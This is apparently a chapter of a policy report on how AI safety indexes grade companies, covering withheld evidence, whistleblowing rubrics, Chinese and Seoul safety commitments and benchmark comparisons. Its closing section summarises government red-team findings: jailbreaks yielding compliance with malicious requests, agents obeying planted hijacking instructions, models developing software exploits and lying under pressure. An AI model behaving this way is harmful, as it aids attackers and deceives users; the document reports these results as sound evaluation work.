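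A safety index can miss a real safeguard if the company has not disclosed it. The easiest remedy is to send each company its draft scores. Wan and colleagues did this for all 13 companies and gave them a week for a first reply. The discussions that followed raised scores by almost ten points on average. Of the six companies with compiled reports, only Anthropic and DeepSeek took part, and DeepSeek finished six points ahead of Alibaba. Part of that lead may come from DeepSeek's corrections to the draft.

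Whether a company responds also depends on who asks. Zhipu did not respond to the Stanford team in 2025 but answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 under its new name, Z.ai. An evaluator should therefore try again, preferably in Chinese and through someone the company knows, before concluding that it will not cooperate.

### Four reasons for missing evidence

Some evidence is not published online, such as the reports that companies send only to Chinese or European regulators. Companies also keep some information to themselves. For the transparency index, Anthropic described the requested information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information on 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged this on 30. Google sometimes gave a reason, such as the risk that attackers would tamper with its training data.

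An evaluator who finds nothing should therefore separate four cases: evidence that the searchers did not find, evidence that the company withholds by choice, evidence that the law makes it withhold, and a practice that doesn't exist. These questions, asked in order, do most of the sorting:

1. Has someone who reads the company's working language searched its website, code repositories and research papers, and has the company had a chance to correct the result? If not, the evidence counts as not found, and the evaluator should keep looking before giving a score.
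2. Does the company admit that it lacks the practice, or does its conduct show this? If so, the practice is absent.
3. Does the company say that the practice exists but that the law forbids publication? It should name the rule, and a local lawyer should confirm it. If the lawyer agrees, the evidence is withheld by law.
4. Does the company say that the practice exists and decline to publish evidence that it could lawfully release? Then it is withholding the evidence by choice.

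| Case | Transparency score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | None yet | None yet |
| Withheld by law | No credit for the missing evidence, some for naming the rule | A range, until an outsider checks |
| Withheld by choice | No credit | No credit, until an outsider checks |
| Practice absent | No credit | No credit |

The range would run between two grades, one assuming that the company does not follow the practice and one assuming that it does. A company that is legally barred from publishing should be graded this way because its silence is not evidence either way. Suppose that half of all companies run a certain test and that 80% of those publish the result if the law allows it. Out of 100 companies that are free to publish, 40 publish and 60 stay silent, and ten of the silent ones ran the test. A silent company therefore has a one-in-six chance of having run it. If the law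 forbids everyone to publish, all 100 are silent and the chance stays at one in two.

If a company answers no questions, an evaluator can't tell whether it is hiding a test or never ran one. The evaluator should score the practice as absent and note that its absence is unconfirmed. If unresponsive companies got partial credit, a company that had run no tests would do best by not answering.

Few Chinese companies could use the law as an excuse for not publishing safety tests. Some have published safety results for their models, and DeepSeek has published a policy on catastrophic risks, so there does not appear to be a general ban. A company might have a better case for withholding the list of blocked keywords it gives the regulator, but that list has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

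### How Ranking Digital Rights scores companies that the law silences

Ranking Digital Rights has long experience of companies that cannot lawfully answer its questions. The indicators that Ranking Digital Rights (2020) published for its 2020 edition covered 26 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent from China and Yandex and Mail.Ru from Russia. Each indicator consists of several smaller questions, which the researchers answer with one of five codes:

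- "Yes" earns 100 points.
- "Partial" earns 50.
- "No disclosure found" earns nothing.
- "No" also earns nothing, and means that the company has published something on the subject but specifically does not tell users what the question asks.
- "N/A" leaves the question out of the average because it does not apply to the company.

One indicator measures whether companies publish data on government demands for users' information. If the law forbids a company to publish some of this data, the researchers record the ban, but the company loses the points anyway. It can still earn credit on one of the indicator's ten questions by listing the kinds of demand that the law forbids it to disclose.

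Using "N/A" for legal bans would be kinder to companies but misleading. If the law stopped a company from answering four of the ten questions and it earned full credit on three of the other six, it would score 50%, the same as a company that disclosed five of the ten items to its users. The first company would score 30% under the rule that Ranking Digital Rights uses.

In *Chinese tech giants can change*, MacKinnon reports that some people consider it unfair to judge Chinese companies by the same standards, since their low scores partly reflect a government they do not control. She answers that poor performance is still a fact with serious effects on people, whatever a company might have done under another government. In 2020, none of the Chinese companies disclosed anything about government demands for user data. Although the law was to blame, their users still lacked this information.

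Ranking Digital Rights also wants the lost points to draw attention to bad laws, and it encourages companies to campaign for better ones. This is poor advice for companies in China. As MacKinnon recounts, the authorities cancelled the stock market launch of Alibaba's sister company Ant Group after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in public.

Companies still improved under the strict rule where they were free to do so. Zhang reports in *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency* that in the 2025 edition Alibaba gained 21 points for governance, Tencent nearly 15 and Baidu 11, the largest gains of any companies. Zhang credits pressure from foreign investors, so the ranking may have had little influence. Alibaba and Baidu also commented on their draft results for the first time.

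Under the same standard, a company gets credit when its country's law helps users. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires companies to tell users promptly about data breaches. Baidu had disclosed nothing about breaches before the 2019 edition, but by 2020 it and Alibaba disclosed more about them than any other digital platform.

Restrictive laws don't determine a company's score either. Yandex and VK (formerly Mail.Ru) are both Russian, but on questions that appeared in both the 2022 and 2025 editions, Yandex gained 1.07 points while VK lost 2.08, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022*. The law's effects are clearer when one company's scores are compared across categories. Ranking Digital Rights' *Tencent Holdings Limited* gives Tencent 28% for governance but only 15% for freedom of expression, the category that covers censorship.

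AI graders should copy this rule for transparency but not for safety. Ranking Digital Rights measures whether users can find out what happens to their data and posts, so for its purposes a legal ban on disclosure is itself the harm. But a confidential test for weapons knowledge can protect people even if they never read the result.

Wan and colleagues are more lenient about contracts than about laws. If a contract forbids a company to disclose information held by another company, such as the energy its cloud provider used, they generally award the point as long as the company explains the restriction. But a company can negotiate its contracts and can't negotiate its country's laws, so there is little reason to excuse contractual secrecy and be stricter about legal secrecy. A transparency score would be more consistent if it excused neither and gave a little credit for the explanation.

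### Letting an outsider check confidential evidence

Ranking Digital Rights will not change a score unless the company can point to a public document. The Future of Life Institute accepts survey answers, but says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. An evaluator can avoid both limits by relying on a trusted outsider who examines the confidential evidence and publishes a conclusion. The evaluator could then give full credit for a safeguard the outsider confirms, but only partial credit for transparency.

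An outside assessor's account deserves this much trust only if the assessor can see the original results, talk to the people who ran the tests, and publish an unfavourable conclusion. The company should also agree in advance what assessors will examine, so that it cannot invite them only for the tests it expects to pass. Payment can also make an assessment less reliable. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered payment to outside testers, which limited the testers' independence. Its 2026 survey asked about evaluators' financial, governance and commercial ties to the companies.

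Even the leading companies fell short of these conditions in the Summer 2026 edition. The Future of Life Institute reported that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it indicated that the testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use. Assessors embedded in a company, with access similar to an employee's, could examine a model before staff began to rely on it.

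Suppose an embedded assessor reported that a company had tested a model for biological risks and that the results supported its release. A grader could accept this without seeing the test questions, unless redactions hid the reasons for the conclusion. The grader should give credit only for the subjects the report covers, since an assessor who looked only at biological risks has not ruled out any others. If the company delays the report, the grader should withhold credit until it comes out.

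Counting such reports could widen the regional gap if American companies let assessors in and Chinese companies had no comparable way to prove what they do.

### Whether Chinese companies could admit assessors

Chinese companies already allow some outside scrutiny. They can hire an assessor for the filing procedure, and Baidu says that third-party human rights experts help it look for risks throughout the company. Foreigners have also had some influence. MacKinnon describes how Baidu set up committees on data protection and professional ethics after suggestions from Federated Hermes, an international investment manager.

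Foreign regulators can demand more information when a company needs their market. In December 2021 the American securities regulator required full access to the books of Chinese companies listed in the United States and threatened to delist those that did not comply. AI indexes have no such power, but they could offer a better grade in return for information, which would matter mainly to companies that want foreign customers or investors.

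It is hard to imagine DeepSeek giving an American non-profit employee-like access at present. The non-profit's staff would see which chips the company uses. Blankvoort suggests that sanctions may give Chinese developers a reason to hide this, although DeepSeek has disclosed the hardware behind its R1 model. The assessors might also need official permission to take their findings abroad. A Chinese assessor would get access more easily but would have more trouble convincing foreign readers. MacKinnon argues that Chinese technology companies can operate only if they comply with the government's demands, and the same pressure could stop a local assessor from publishing a finding that embarrassed the state.

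A narrower arrangement has a better chance. A Chinese institute could examine a company's tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, using questions agreed with a foreign testing body. The foreign body would then repeat a sample of the tests on the same model. Neither would need to see user data, censorship lists or details of the company's chips. This would fit the proposal by the chair of TC260's safety working group that countries recognise each other's evaluation results. The published conclusion could be a single page stating who the testers were, which dangers they covered and whether the company had acted on the results.

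If a Chinese company turned down such an offer when the law allowed it to accept, a grader could fairly treat its evidence as withheld by choice. If the authorities forbade the company to take part, the grader should give its safety grade as a range.

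## Rewriting a criterion so that different practices can meet it

Even if an outside assessor confirms that a safeguard exists, the company gets no credit when the criterion requires something else. For example, a company's engineers may be able to safely take a warning to a committee that can stop a release, but the company scores nothing on an indicator that counts only published whistleblowing policies. The evaluator has to rewrite the indicator to measure whether staff can report concerns safely, and then decide which arrangements are good enough.

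### Comparing what rules do

Comparative lawyers call two arrangements functionally equivalent if they do the same job. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz built their standard textbook, *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, around this idea, and advised researchers to start from a practical problem rather than from a legal term they knew at home. For example, it is better to ask how a foreign country protects people who sign contracts in haste than to ask which formalities it requires for a contract. A lawyer who asks about formalities may find none and conclude that the country does not protect these people, when it may do so in some other way.

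Zweigert wrote in 1971 that functionality was the basic principle of all comparative law. Michaels (2006), in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, answers that if everyone in the field is a functionalist, the word can't mean much. He distinguishes at least seven concepts of function, which comparative lawyers tend to mix. He keeps the core idea that institutions are comparable if they fulfil similar functions, even if one of them is not a legal institution. But he concludes that the method is strong for understanding and comparing laws and weak for evaluating them.

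Knowing that a hotline and a company policy serve the same purpose doesn't tell a grader whether either serves it well, which is what the grader has to judge. A practice may also serve more than one purpose. A published policy protects staff and lets outsiders check its terms, while an unpublished one can at best do the first. Zweigert and Kötz presumed that developed legal systems reach similar results on most practical problems. A grader who presumed the same of AI companies would be assuming what the grading is meant to test.

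### What food and banking regulators ask for

Regulators use equivalence to make binding decisions, so they have had to add a way to measure quality. Article 4 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires an importing country to accept foreign safety measures that differ from its own if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that they reach the level of protection the importer has chosen. The exporter must also give the importer reasonable access for inspections and tests. The exporter can therefore choose its own methods, but it must prove that they meet the importer's standard.

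This arrangement has failed both by being too strict and by being too lax. Developing countries complained that importers demanded identical measures, even though the agreement provided for equivalent ones. In 2001 the WTO's members decided that an importer should explain the purpose of its measure, state the level of protection it wants, and normally answer a request within six months. Politics can still interfere. The US Department of Agriculture accepted China's system for processing poultry in 2006, but Congress then refused to fund the imports. A WTO panel ruled against the United States in 2010, partly because Congress had not based the ban on a risk assessment.

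Brazilian beef shows the opposite failure, in which the rules were good enough on paper but the people applying them were not. The United States accepted Brazil's controls on fresh beef as equivalent in 2016. The next year, Brazilian police accused meat inspectors of taking bribes, and American officials began checking every shipment. They turned away 11% of the fresh beef, compared with about 1% of shipments from other countries, and suspended imports.

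American regulators of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, have a similar system called substituted compliance. A foreign bank that trades with American customers may follow its home country's rules instead of American ones if the Commodity Futures Trading Commission finds them comparable and equally comprehensive. The commission compares the rules subject by subject, so it can accept a country's rules on one subject and reject them on another. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs a parallel system, also considers how effectively the foreign authority supervises and punishes banks, and requires an agreement to share information.

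The weak point here was the scope of the rules. Many American rules covered a bank's foreign affiliate only if the American parent guaranteed its contracts, so several large banks dropped the guarantees. They avoided the rules without any false finding of equivalence, but the effect on protection was the same. Equivalence talks can also take a long time. European and American officials argued for years about clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect deposits in case one side defaults. The Europeans required deposits large enough to cover two days of price movements. The Americans required enough for only one day but counted each customer's position separately, so which rule required larger deposits depended on the customers. The two sides did not reach an agreement until 2016.

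### A procedure in five steps

An evaluator can adapt these systems to an AI index:

1. **Name the job.** The evaluator describes the result the indicator should secure, in words that mention no document or institution. An importer that won't state its level of protection can reject anything, and so can a grader.
2. **List the practices that could do the job.** People who know each legal system should help to write the list. Anyone may propose an addition, but the evaluator adds it only between editions and then rescores every company on it.
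3. **Set the proof for each practice.** The proof should show that the practice works, because Brazil's rules looked sound until somebody opened the containers.
4. **Put the burden on the company.** The evaluator still has to search properly in the company's own language. But a company that says an unusual arrangement is as good as the usual one has to demonstrate it, and must let somebody inspect it.
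5. **Fix the pass mark before looking at any company.** Graders who already know the results can, without meaning to, choose a mark that produces the ranking they expected.

The procedure applies only to indicators that measure a means, according to the sorting test set out earlier.

### Whistleblowing in the present index

Whistleblowing criteria need rewriting more than most, because three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing. The first covers how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes. The second rates the policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, with a 0 for any item on which no information is available. The Future of Life Institute took these items from an international standard, a business association's guidelines, the EU's whistleblower directive and its own list of AI dangers. The third covers the company's record, including retaliation and agreements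 that forbid staff to criticise it.

| Company | Policy quality, out of 10 (2026) | Governance grade, December 2025 | Governance grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | B- | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | C- | C- |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | D | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | 0.5 | Not covered | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | D | F |
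| Z.ai | 0.0 | D | F |

The first question on whistleblowing in the Future of Life Institute's survey let a company say that it had a public policy, a private one or none. In the summer of 2025 Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, chose "Prefer not to answer", which skipped the rest of the section, according to the survey responses published by the institute. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) records that the company chose the same option that winter. In 2026 it reported no changes since the previous year, so it has still not said whether it has a whistleblowing policy.

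The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Z.ai a D for governance. Six months later the company got an F, although it had disclosed nothing new. The reviewers in 2026 disagreed about how to interpret a company's silence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The absence of such reports is weak evidence at a company where staff may have no way to complain. But when a grade changes this much without new information from the company, the indicator leaves too much to each reviewer's interpretation.

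In answer to a related question, Z.ai did tell the Future of Life Institute that a written policy requires it to notify a regulator promptly if tests show an unacceptable risk, even in a model it will not release. OpenAI said that it had no such policy. Z.ai's policy deserves credit as incident reporting if the company can prove it, but it can't replace whistleblowing, which is for cases where managers know about a danger and keep quiet.

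### What the law gives an employee

European law provides much of what the index measures. Under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, a company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. It must acknowledge a report within seven days, give feedback within three months and keep the employee's identity confidential. Staff may also go directly to an authority, and in some circumstances to the press. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, it must prove that it had another reason.

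Mistral nevertheless scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, for feedback within three months and for confidentiality. The institute took these items partly from the directive, and Mistral is the only company in the index whose home country has to apply it. By a rough count, the directive makes 11 of the 29 items compulsory. Full marks on those would raise Mistral's score from 0.5 to about 3.5, well above xAI's and somewhat below Meta's.

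That figure is an upper limit. Mistral may not comply, and the directive covers only breaches of listed areas of EU law, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. French law also protects people who report a threat to the public interest, so it could cover a Mistral engineer who warns of a danger that breaks no rule. Mistral also says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. A grader who applied the four-question test for legal credit would give Mistral part of the difference and ask for evidence of the rest.

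American companies lose points in the same way. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic risk, and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has a similar provision. Yet OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all scored zero for anonymous two-way reporting. The Californian protection covers only employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, but it still warrants some credit.

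On China, the institute's summary of the law consists of one sentence, which says that the country has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety. China indeed has no general whistleblower law, but it has pieces of one:

- The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and tells the authorities to keep the person's identity confidential.
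- The 2023 measures on generative AI let users report a service that breaks the rules.
- In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a whistleblower system with large rewards and strict protection for people who expose serious violations or major hidden dangers.
- Market regulators can pay up to one million yuan for a report of a serious offence.

People can also call 12345, the general government hotline, or 12377, which takes reports of illegal and harmful online content. None of these rules was written for an engineer who discovers that an unreleased model can design a pathogen. If the company dismissed her, she would have to rely mainly on ordinary labour law.

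### What a state hotline can and cannot replace

A hotline can fill one role well, that of a recipient outside the company with real power. Chinese regulators can suspend a service or have it removed from app stores, which a board committee in California might hesitate to do to its own product. A hotline is also open to contractors and former staff, whom some company policies leave out.

The hotline is a poor substitute for the rest. The person who answers is unlikely to understand a warning about a model that behaves differently when it notices a test, and the case may pass through several offices before it reaches someone who does. Officials may also have no grounds to act, because binding Chinese rules do not cover most dangerous abilities. The hotline does not stop a manager from guessing who called. And if the local government has invested in the company, or the danger would embarrass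 officials, the caller has no one else to report it to.

Going public is risky in China. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. At Alibaba, whose code of ethics promises no retaliation, an employee publicly accused a manager of sexual assault in 2021 after internal complaints had failed. The company dismissed the manager, and three months later it dismissed her too, accusing her of spreading false information.

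Western companies have similar gaps between policy and practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its full policy only after journalists revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Meta has a detailed policy, but obtained an arbitration ruling under which its former director Sarah Wynn-Williams faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach of a ban on criticising the company. A rewritten indicator should therefore give less weight to the commitments in a policy and more to what happens to people who use it.

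### A new rubric, tried on four invented companies

The job of a whistleblowing system is to let an employee who sees a serious danger tell someone able to stop it, without suffering for it. This job has five parts:

| Part | Practices that could do it | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Power: the warning reaches someone who can stop the danger | Board committee, safety committee with a veto, regulator | An assessor follows a test report to the person who decides |
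| Understanding: that person can judge a technical warning | Engineers on the committee, independent experts on call | Names and qualifications, shown to the assessor |
| Protection: the employee keeps her job and, if she wishes, her anonymity | Company rule, contract, statute | Contracts, past cases and an anonymous staff survey |
| Scope: a danger counts even if it breaks no rule | Company policy, broad statute | The text, and examples of reports the company accepted |
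| Second route: someone else will listen if the first person does nothing | Outside ombudsman, regulator, protected disclosure to the press | Written permission, which staff know about |

The institute's guidance already suggests a test of whistleblower protection that would work in any country. A company passes if at least 70% of its staff say in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and if there has been no credible case of retaliation in the past two years.

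For each part, a company gets one point if an outsider has confirmed that the arrangement is in force, two if it has also worked in a real case or a realistic drill, and zero otherwise. To pass, a company needs at least one point for every part and seven in total, so at least two parts must have worked in a real case or drill.

Four imaginary companies can serve as examples. Alder, in California, publishes a good whistleblowing policy, and its staff use it. Birch, in Shanghai, publishes no policy, but its engineers can take warnings to a safety committee that has already held back a model. They may also write to a named technical official at the regulator, and their contracts forbid retaliation. An independent assessor has checked all this and published a one-page summary. Cedar, in Hangzhou, tells its staff to call the government hotline. Dogwood, in Texas, has a policy as good as Alder's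 but recently dismissed an engineer for using it.

For the old rubric, this calculation weights publication, policy quality and record equally, though real reviewers choose their own weights. It scores an unknown record as 5 out of 10.

| Company | Old: publication, quality, record | Old average | New: power, understanding, protection, scope, second route | New total | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
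| Alder | 10, 6, 8 | 8.0 | 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 8 | Pass |
| Birch | 0, 0, 5 | 1.7 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | Pass |
| Cedar | 0, 0, 5 | 1.7 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Fail |
| Dogwood | 10, 6, 2 | 6.0 | 2, 2, 0, 2, 1 | 7 | Fail |

The old rubric doesn't distinguish Birch from Cedar, although only one of them has a system that works. It also scores Dogwood far above Birch. Under the new rubric, Dogwood gets as many points as Birch but fails, because an employee who has seen a colleague dismissed is unlikely to make the next report. Birch would still score low on transparency, which is graded separately.

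The new rubric would change little at first for the Chinese companies. Z.ai and DeepSeek have shown no arrangement, so both would still fail. Alibaba has a compliance officer who takes reports, but it would need to show that its treatment of people who make reports has improved since 2021. Mistral has the most to gain, since French law already provides several of the parts it needs. The leading American companies would have to do more than they do now, because a published policy proves that rules exist but not that anyone has used them safely.

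### Two sets of company promises

Graders can use the same procedure to compare the Seoul commitments with China's AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed in December 2024. They signed through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body whose secretariat is at CAICT. The safety index has an indicator for signing the Seoul commitments but none for signing the Chinese ones. Whether that is unfair depends on what each text commits its signatories to do.

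| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | China's AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before training | Red-team models before release |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources for managing risk | Set up a team or structure for managing safety risks |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data and computing infrastructure |
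| Openness | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025 | Disclose more about what models can do and where they fall short |
| Danger line | Define the level of risk that would be intolerable | None |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below that level | None |

The Seoul and Chinese commitments are much the same on testing and responsibility, and a grader should treat them alike there. But only the Seoul commitments call for companies to decide in advance what would stop a release, which is the main purpose of a safety framework. A July 2025 revision of the Chinese commitments added passages on the risks of the most advanced models, but no promise to stop. Signing the Chinese commitments is therefore not equivalent to signing the Seoul ones on this point.

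Both signatures look less important given what the signatories did afterwards. Of the seven companies in the index that signed at Seoul, Z.ai and Mistral had still not published a framework by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Four of the other five had weakened their promises to stop, the strictest part of what they had signed.

There is less evidence on the Chinese commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba have safety teams, as promised, and Z.ai told the institute that its team has more than ten technical staff. Z.ai reported in December 2025 that CAICT had examined GLM-4.6 for "general safety issues", but in 2026 it said it had commissioned no independent test before release. This does not breach the Chinese text, which does not require outside testers, but there is little sign here that scrutiny is growing.

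DeepSeek did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, but the release committee in its December 2026 policy comes close to the signatories' central promise. A grader using a functional criterion would disregard who signed, read DeepSeek's policy, and watch whether the committee ever blocks a release.

### Keeping equivalence from becoming a loophole

Rewriting criteria this way could let weak companies claim that whatever they already do is equivalent to what they lack, and graders who are afraid of seeming parochial may agree. The history of food and banking rules suggests that good intentions won't prevent this. Three rules would make this abuse much harder.

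The first turns the earlier caution about pledges and drafts into a rule that an intention scores zero until the company can show the practice in operation. DeepSeek's new policy would therefore earn credit now for the rules it contains, and more once the committee has decided a case. This also settles the dispute about signatures, because signing either the Seoul commitments or the Chinese ones would earn no points by itself.

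Western companies must supply the same proof. In the summer of 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff needed management's approval to begin an investigation and that the company did not allow anonymous reports. By December, xAI said that these staff could investigate even senior managers independently and that anonymous reports were welcome. The policy is private, so nobody outside the company can tell whether xAI changed its rules or only its answers. Google DeepMind said in the 2026 survey that it had fully implemented its safety framework. An evaluator who would check such statements before accepting them from Alibaba should do the same for xAI and Google DeepMind.

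Finally, each essential part of the job needs a minimum score that strengths elsewhere cannot offset. A total or average can hide a failure in one of these parts, as Dogwood's seven points do. The present index has no such minimum, so a company could in principle fail risk assessment completely and still get a C overall, because five domain grades of B- and one F average 2.25. With minimum scores, however, a single mistaken zero can fail a good company, so it becomes more important to send companies their draft scores.

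Flexible criteria give graders more discretion, and they may be more generous to familiar substitutes than to foreign ones, as happened with the index of shareholder rights that Spamann rechecked. Publishing every decision on equivalence would help. If a grader accepts Google's code of conduct in place of a whistleblowing policy, Alibaba can point to the decision and ask for the same treatment of its own code. The evaluator should also be ready to withdraw a finding of equivalence when inspection shows that the substitute has stopped working, as the United States did with Brazilian beef.

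## Checking the grades against tests of the models

American officials found the problems with Brazilian beef by inspecting shipments rather than rereading Brazil's rules. An evaluator of AI companies can similarly test the models those companies release. The governance criteria become suspect if companies with poor governance grades release models that are as safe as anyone else's. If their models are also less safe, that supports the low grades with evidence that depends much less on publishing habits or legal systems.

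Poor test results are stronger evidence for a low grade than good results are against one. Governance is mostly meant to prevent disasters that have not happened yet, so a company with no safeguards can still release a harmless model.

### The benchmarks inside the safety index

The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers results from four sets of safety benchmarks. They cover the flagship models of every company in the index except Meta:

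- Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination.
- AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests that a model should refuse.
- TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.
- The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has a collection of six tests. They include whether a model answers hazardous questions about viruses and whether it lies under pressure.

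These results already count towards the grade for current harms, so comparing them with the overall score would partly compare them with themselves. The table instead converts each company's letter grades in the other five domains into points and averages them. The last column ranks the companies by their average position on the four benchmark sets.

| Company | Grades, other five domains | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Rank on tests |
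|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.52 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | 6 |
| xAI | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | 3 |
| Z.ai | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | 7 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | 8 |

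The four American-owned companies average 1.78 in the grades, and the three Chinese companies average 0.32. The test results are much closer. The American companies lead on HELM Safety (0.92 to 0.86), the two groups tie on TrustLLM, and the Chinese companies are slightly ahead on AIR-Bench (0.86 to 0.83). Only the Center for AI Safety's collection, where lower scores are better, shows a wide American lead (45.5 to 57.0).

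Even there, the results don't divide neatly by country. Anthropic's and xAI's models answered fewer than half of the hazardous virology questions, while OpenAI's answered 84%. Google's and Alibaba's both answered 99.5%, and the other Chinese models and Mistral's answered at least 98%. Under pressure, Z.ai's model lied slightly less often than Anthropic's (15.8% compared with 17.1%) and far less often than Google's (53.8%).

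Alibaba's results are the hardest to reconcile with the governance criteria. It has no published safety framework and its grades are about a quarter of Google DeepMind's, yet its model did better than Google DeepMind's on all four benchmark sets. It has a small lead on the Center for AI Safety's collection only because it has no result for a test of attacks on AI agents, on which most companies did badly. If that test were excluded, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead.

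### How closely the grades and the tests agree

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the five-domain grades and the combined test ranking is 0.78. Using only the governance and accountability grade gives 0.74. The result depends heavily on the benchmark. It is 0.83 for the Center for AI Safety's collection, 0.72 for HELM Safety, 0.59 for TrustLLM and 0.29 for AIR-Bench.

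Companies with better grades therefore tend to have better-behaved models. If the two orderings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.78 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But eight companies are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 (almost no relationship) to 0.96 (an almost perfect one).

Most of the agreement comes from the two companies at the top and the one at the bottom. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, five companies remain. The grades put them in the order Google DeepMind, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek, and the tests in the order Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, xAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek. Google is three places out, Alibaba and Z.ai two each, and xAI one. The squares of these differences add up to 18, and the standard formula gives

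1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.10.

Removing extreme cases nearly always lowers a correlation, so the drop doesn't prove that the grades are meaningless for the middle companies. The order of those companies is also uncertain, because the institute publishes letters instead of points for each domain. If their true order is the one most favourable to the grades, the correlation rises to 0.40, but with only five companies that still can't be distinguished from chance.

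If the true correlation were 0.5, an analyst with eight companies would miss it about two times in three. To detect it four times in five, the analyst would need about 24 companies, more than any index now covers.

For now, the tests support placing Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Mistral at the bottom. They do not support the large gap between Google DeepMind and the two better Chinese companies, Alibaba and Z.ai. Either the index is missing real safeguards at those two companies, or these benchmarks are too easy to reveal what the companies lack.

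### Harder tests by the American and British governments

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models more aggressively. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When its testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions that outsiders had planted to divert them from the user's task.

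Z.ai did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent, and none worked on GLM-5.2. The model also refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, with or without a jailbreak. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

Z.ai's model did worse on practical tasks. In ten of them, testers asked it to develop a working attack on real software, step by step, and it never refused. This helps explain why Z.ai does so well on AIR-Bench, where its previous model scored higher than any other company's on the group of risks that includes cybersecurity. AIR-Bench checks whether a model declines plainly improper requests, so a model can learn to recognise those requests and still do the same work when nobody describes it as a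 crime.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the same weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

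The American models ran without their outer safeguards in that comparison because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do, not how often they would refuse. The danger to the public depends on both. A weak model that never refuses may do less harm than a strong one that refuses nine times in ten, so a benchmark of refusals alone isn't enough to show which is more dangerous.

Two features of CAISI's method limit what a grader can conclude from its results. First, when CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it used the American models through their companies' commercial services, with the filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek adds to its own service. CAISI warns that testing through those services could give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

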